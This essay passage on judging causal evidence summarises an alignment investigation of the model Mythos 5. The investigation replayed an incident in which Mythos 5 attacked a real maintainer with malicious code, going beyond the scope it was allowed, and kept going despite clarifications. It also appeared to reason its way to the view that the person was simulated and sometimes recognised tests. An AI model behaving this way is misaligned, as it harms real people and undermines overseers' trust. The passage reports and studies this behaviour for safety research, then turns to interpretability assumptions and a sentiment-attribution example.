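In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed part of it instead. When a task runs long, the model condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, while another AI system simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and recorded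 how often the model continued the attack. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

About four of the clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to usually answer that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but with all 16 it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. By the formula for samples with no exceptions, the true continuation rate is above 89% with 95% confidence, so the clarifications would have stopped at most about one in eight of the replays that continued without them.

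A direct instruction not to attack had much more effect. When the researchers added one to a summary that already had the 16 clarifications, the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Since the rate without the instruction was close to 100%, the two bounds on the probability of necessity are nearly equal. A replay that continued without the instruction would have had about an 88% chance of stopping with it, or between 69% and 97% after allowing for sampling error. The researchers did not report the effect of adding the instruction without the clarifications.

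These rates are good evidence about the state where the replays began. They make it unlikely that the last step of the original attack was a fluke, or that a few more facts about the maintainer would have prevented it. They are weaker evidence about how the run reached that state. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of the 43 original runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so a model that almost always continues an attack may start one much less often.

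The replays also differed from the original even when they included no clarifications. The original summary called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such misleading terms in every condition, so their results do not show how much those terms contributed. The simulated environment could also have affected the model, although only 9% of replays showed Mythos 5 considering whether its tools were simulated.

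To find out whether the behaviour was limited to this incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. These results support a claim about similar cases, though the researchers warn that newer models recognise such tests more often and may behave differently outside them.

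Their wording becomes more cautious as the evidence gets weaker. They state the attack rates as findings. They say that Mythos 5 "likely" engages in motivated reasoning, because it gave many invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated and none that the maintainer was real. This imbalance is weaker evidence than it seems, since the maintainer was real and arguments for a wrong conclusion are more likely to be flawed. They present the claim that training favoured this kind of reasoning only as a hypothesis, and say what data they would need to test it.

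### Stating the assumptions

Readers can judge such a claim only if they know what must be true for the evidence to support it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers who study models' internals rarely state these assumptions. They usually report that an explanation passed some test, such as a circuit reproducing a model's answers. The paper points out that passing such a test does not rule out other explanations.

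The paper contains several audits, so summaries of it give different numbers of audited papers. The main audit covers ten papers, which the author chose deliberately and coded alone. An extension covers 30 papers. Two people coded each one, and the author separately coded 20 of them. None of the audits found a paper with a section dedicated to identification assumptions. In the extension, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers presented a test result as if it established a causal claim, depending on how the author resolved disagreements between the coders.

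The extension is weak evidence for the first finding because the coders read only abstracts and basic information about each paper, and an abstract would rarely show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The main audit is better evidence of a gap, but ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the gap is. The paper acknowledges this limit and treats the exact counts from the extension as uncertain.

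The proposed remedy is for researchers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each main assumption, they should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the circuit that handles indirect objects, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task and that patching does not activate a normally idle route.

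The paper answers the objection that such sections would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions from routine checklists. The last requirement is probably the hardest to satisfy with boilerplate, because it calls for stating what the conclusion would be without the assumption. In the hint example, an auditor who reports a probability of necessity of 0.43 would write: "This assumes that the hint never changes an A into a B. Without that assumption, the probability could be as high as 0.86."

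An exact result, such as the effect of deleting "gorgeous", needs a much shorter list. The list grows when the analyst makes a claim about the concept of praise instead of the deleted word, or about the mechanism that produced the output instead of the output itself.

### The verdict on "gorgeous"

The original claim was that "gorgeous" was responsible for the positive label. A plain yes would suggest that the label depended on the word, and a plain no would suggest that the word had no effect. The report should also leave out the Shapley value of 0.213, which readers could mistake for the effect of deleting the word. With the model's version and the date of the test added, it could read:

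> "Gorgeous" slightly raised the probability of a positive label, but the model would have labelled this review positive without it. Deleting the word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.90. Replacing it lowers the probability by 0.01 on average if the new words fit the rest of the review, and by 0.15 if they come from all reviews. Deleting any one or two of "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" leaves the label positive. Deleting all three lowers the probability to 0.50, which favours neither label. These results apply to this review and this version of the model. We did not test how the model combines the words or how it treats "gorgeous" in other reviews.
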